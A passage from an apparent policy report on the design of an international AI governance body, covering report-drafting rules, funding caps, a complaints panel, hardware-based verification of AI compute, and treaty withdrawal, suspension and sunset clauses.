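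The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise for the UN AI Panel in which an advisory council could amend the text by a two-thirds vote. The table compares this compromise with the other two methods.

| | IPCC summary | International AI Safety Report | Oxford Martin proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who settles disputed wording | Governments, by consensus | The chair | An advisory council, by two-thirds on each amendment |
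| What a dissenter can do | Block the sentence | Add a footnote or appendix entry | Have the dissent noted |
| Pace | Cycles of up to seven years | Editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with two updates between them | Not tried |
| Main danger | Delay and diluted findings | A biased chair | A majority that votes down an accurate sentence |

Because AI changes so fast, a report controlled by its writers is probably the best of the three, provided that dissent is easy to find. The IPCC's practice of publishing governments' comments and the authors' responses is worth copying. Crippa and Bayer could look for national bias only because those records exist.

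### Money and the host state

Limiting the share of funding from any one donor addresses the fear that a rich state or company could buy control. The UN already caps each member's dues at 22 percent of the regular budget. In 1985 Swedish Prime Minister Olof Palme proposed lowering the cap, then 25 percent, to 10 or 12 percent so that the UN would depend less on its largest payer.

If an AI body copied the UN's current scale, the United States would pay 22 percent of the budget and China about 20 percent. Capping each at 10 percent would cut their combined share from about 42 percent to 20 percent. The other members' share would rise from about 58 percent to 80 percent, increasing their bills by more than a third. Many would object to covering the difference for the two richest AI powers.

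The limit should cover gifts as well as dues, and gifts from a company and its foundation should be counted together. For an AI body, the most valuable gifts might be computing time and access to models. These are hard to price, and a lab could withdraw them soon after the body published a report criticizing it.

Assessed dues would make the income steadier, but only if members adopt a budget. Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) reported in March that the IPCC's finances had come under pressure after the American withdrawal. In October its members could not agree on a budget for the rest of the assessment cycle, and Carbon Brief described a "serious funding crisis". To guard against this kind of deadlock, the EU may spend up to a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month if its members have not adopted a new one by the start of the year. Scher and colleagues would instead assess dues only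 on members of their Executive Council, so either the United States or China could cripple the technical staff by not paying.

A host country's power over visas and police matters less if an international body can meet elsewhere. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and the UN General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva so that he could speak. The treaty creating an AI body could guarantee its right to meet outside the host country and require it to keep copies of its records in a second country.

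Basing an organization in a country without a frontier AI lab would not stop other governments from trying to spy on it. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers with hacking equipment in a car beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. Russia denied any wrongdoing. The International AI Safety Report has no permanent host yet, and the UK government (2025) agreed to provide its secretariat until participating countries choose one.

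### A panel to hear complaints

Staff rules and funding limits are meant to prevent bias. If these fail, a state or company can take its case to a complaints panel. For example, if an AI body found that a lab had hidden an accident, the lab could ask the panel to check the evidence and have the lab's reply published with the finding.

Interpol's files commission shows the value of binding decisions and the harm of slow ones. The World Bank's Inspection Panel, which hears complaints from people harmed by projects the Bank finances, has stronger rules on independence. Its members serve one five-year term and may never work for the Bank afterwards. But the panel cannot order a remedy, and the Bank's board decides what to do about its findings.

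The UN ombudsperson for the sanctions list on al-Qaida and the Islamic State has more effect. When the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the removal takes effect after 60 days unless all 15 states on the sanctions committee agree to keep the name listed, or a member sends the case to the Security Council. A similar rule in an AI body would stop one hostile state from blocking the removal of an unfair finding. It could also help a guilty lab, because if a panel wrongly recommended clearing the lab, a single friendly government could prevent the other members from overruling the panel.

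Labs have many lawyers and could file complaints just to gain time. The body could limit this by keeping urgent safety measures in force during a review and giving the panel a deadline of, say, 30 days. Small states would need help with legal costs, or the panel would mostly serve companies and rich governments.

### Technical checks that rely less on officials

Governments would not have to trust inspectors as much if they could check some facts themselves. Most proposals focus on chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods and finds that those most useful for verifying a treaty are the least developed. The table combines some of these ratings with others from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) and a design from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted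 Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | What it can show | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in a building | Established |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Which chips are in a building, with less certainty | Relatively established |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Usable now |
| Software that classifies computing work | Whether chips are training an AI model | Usable where the operator cooperates |
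| Signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | New |
| Network taps | Whether the data entering and leaving match the operator's account | Proposed design |
| Tamper-resistant counters in chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Needs research and development |

In the signal-delay method, a chip that answers a trusted server within two milliseconds cannot be more than 300 km away, because light could not travel further and back in that time. Each government could run its own servers. The test does not show what the chip is computing.

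Cankaya and colleagues try to show what a data centre is doing without copying its secrets to an inspector's laptop:

1. Devices on every cable that carries data in or out record a hash of the traffic. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.
2. The operator keeps the data, and the inspectors keep the hashes.
3. Later, inspectors pick some of the hashes and demand the matching data.
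4. The operator sends the data to a secure facility, which checks them against the hash and against the treaty's rules.

The design avoids any processor that both sides would have to trust. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. Even a perfect device could not reveal undeclared data centres, so intelligence agencies would still have to look for them.

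Counters inside chips would be harder to evade but will take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment, so if work began now, the counters would be common between 2032 and 2034. Software that recognises AI training has reached 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Even if the engineering succeeds, legal, commercial or sovereignty objections may stop a government from installing these tools. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), another survey of these methods, does not cover those objections.

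Until such devices are ready, inspectors need physical access, and rival states can each send their own. Argentina and Brazil have done this since the early 1990s through a joint agency that sends each country's inspectors to the other's nuclear sites. The IAEA also inspects those sites. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, American and Chinese inspectors would likewise both be on site, and could not take away data or storage devices.

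Parallel checks do not require anyone to be neutral. If American and Chinese experts both report that a lab kept to the limit, other countries have good reason to believe it. If the two disagree, other countries learn little, and the body needs its own staff or a third country's experts to settle the matter. States without intelligence agencies or AI specialists would also still depend on what the two powers told them.

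### Notice periods, suspension and sunset clauses

A right to leave reassures a government that fears every kind of bias, because it limits how long a captured body could do harm. It also weakens the body, because members cannot rely on the promises of a rival that may soon leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a withdrawing state to give three months' notice and describe the "extraordinary events" behind its decision. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it needed to give only one more day's notice. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

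A state could act much faster after leaving an AI treaty. By Scher and colleagues' figures, Nvidia's H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second. A data centre with 100,000 of them, running at 40 percent of that speed, performs about 4 × 10^19 operations a second. It would pass their limit of 10^24 operations in about seven hours and reach 10^26, a hundred times the limit, in about a month. Most of the time other members had to respond would therefore be the notice period. A year's notice would be safer than three months', with inspectors and monitoring in place until the last day.

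But a government that believed the inspectors were spies would not want to admit them for another year. The body could offer to suspend visits to such a member for a short time while the complaints panel examined the charge. The member's chips would stay sealed and remote monitoring would continue. Without an agreed procedure, a state may declare a suspension on its own terms, as Russia did in February 2023 with New START, its nuclear treaty with the United States. The treaty had no provision for suspension, and inspections never resumed before it expired in February 2026.

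Members can also suspend another member's voting rights. In April 2021 the OPCW's members took away Syria's vote after investigators concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons. Unlike expulsion, this penalty keeps the offender bound by its obligations, but it would matter little to a state that expected to be outvoted anyway.

Scher and colleagues would discourage exit by denying AI chips to states outside the treaty. That would be a serious threat to weaker members such as Brazil or Kenya. It would do much less to deter the United States, whose departure would do the most damage, because US companies design most of the leading chips.

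A sunset clause ends a treaty on a fixed date unless members renew it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of its members could extend it for everyone. They extended it indefinitely in 1995. If renewal had required unanimity, any member could have demanded concessions in exchange for its consent. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions they propose to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades, because a lapse at the wrong moment could restart the AI race.

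Sunset clauses could apply to individual powers instead of the whole organization. The right to inspect labs might expire after five years unless two-thirds of members, including a majority of those with frontier labs, voted to renew it. Scientific reports and accident warnings would continue either way. The United States or China could still end inspections by refusing to renew them, but unlike with an ordinary exit, both would know the date years ahead and could negotiate while inspections continued.
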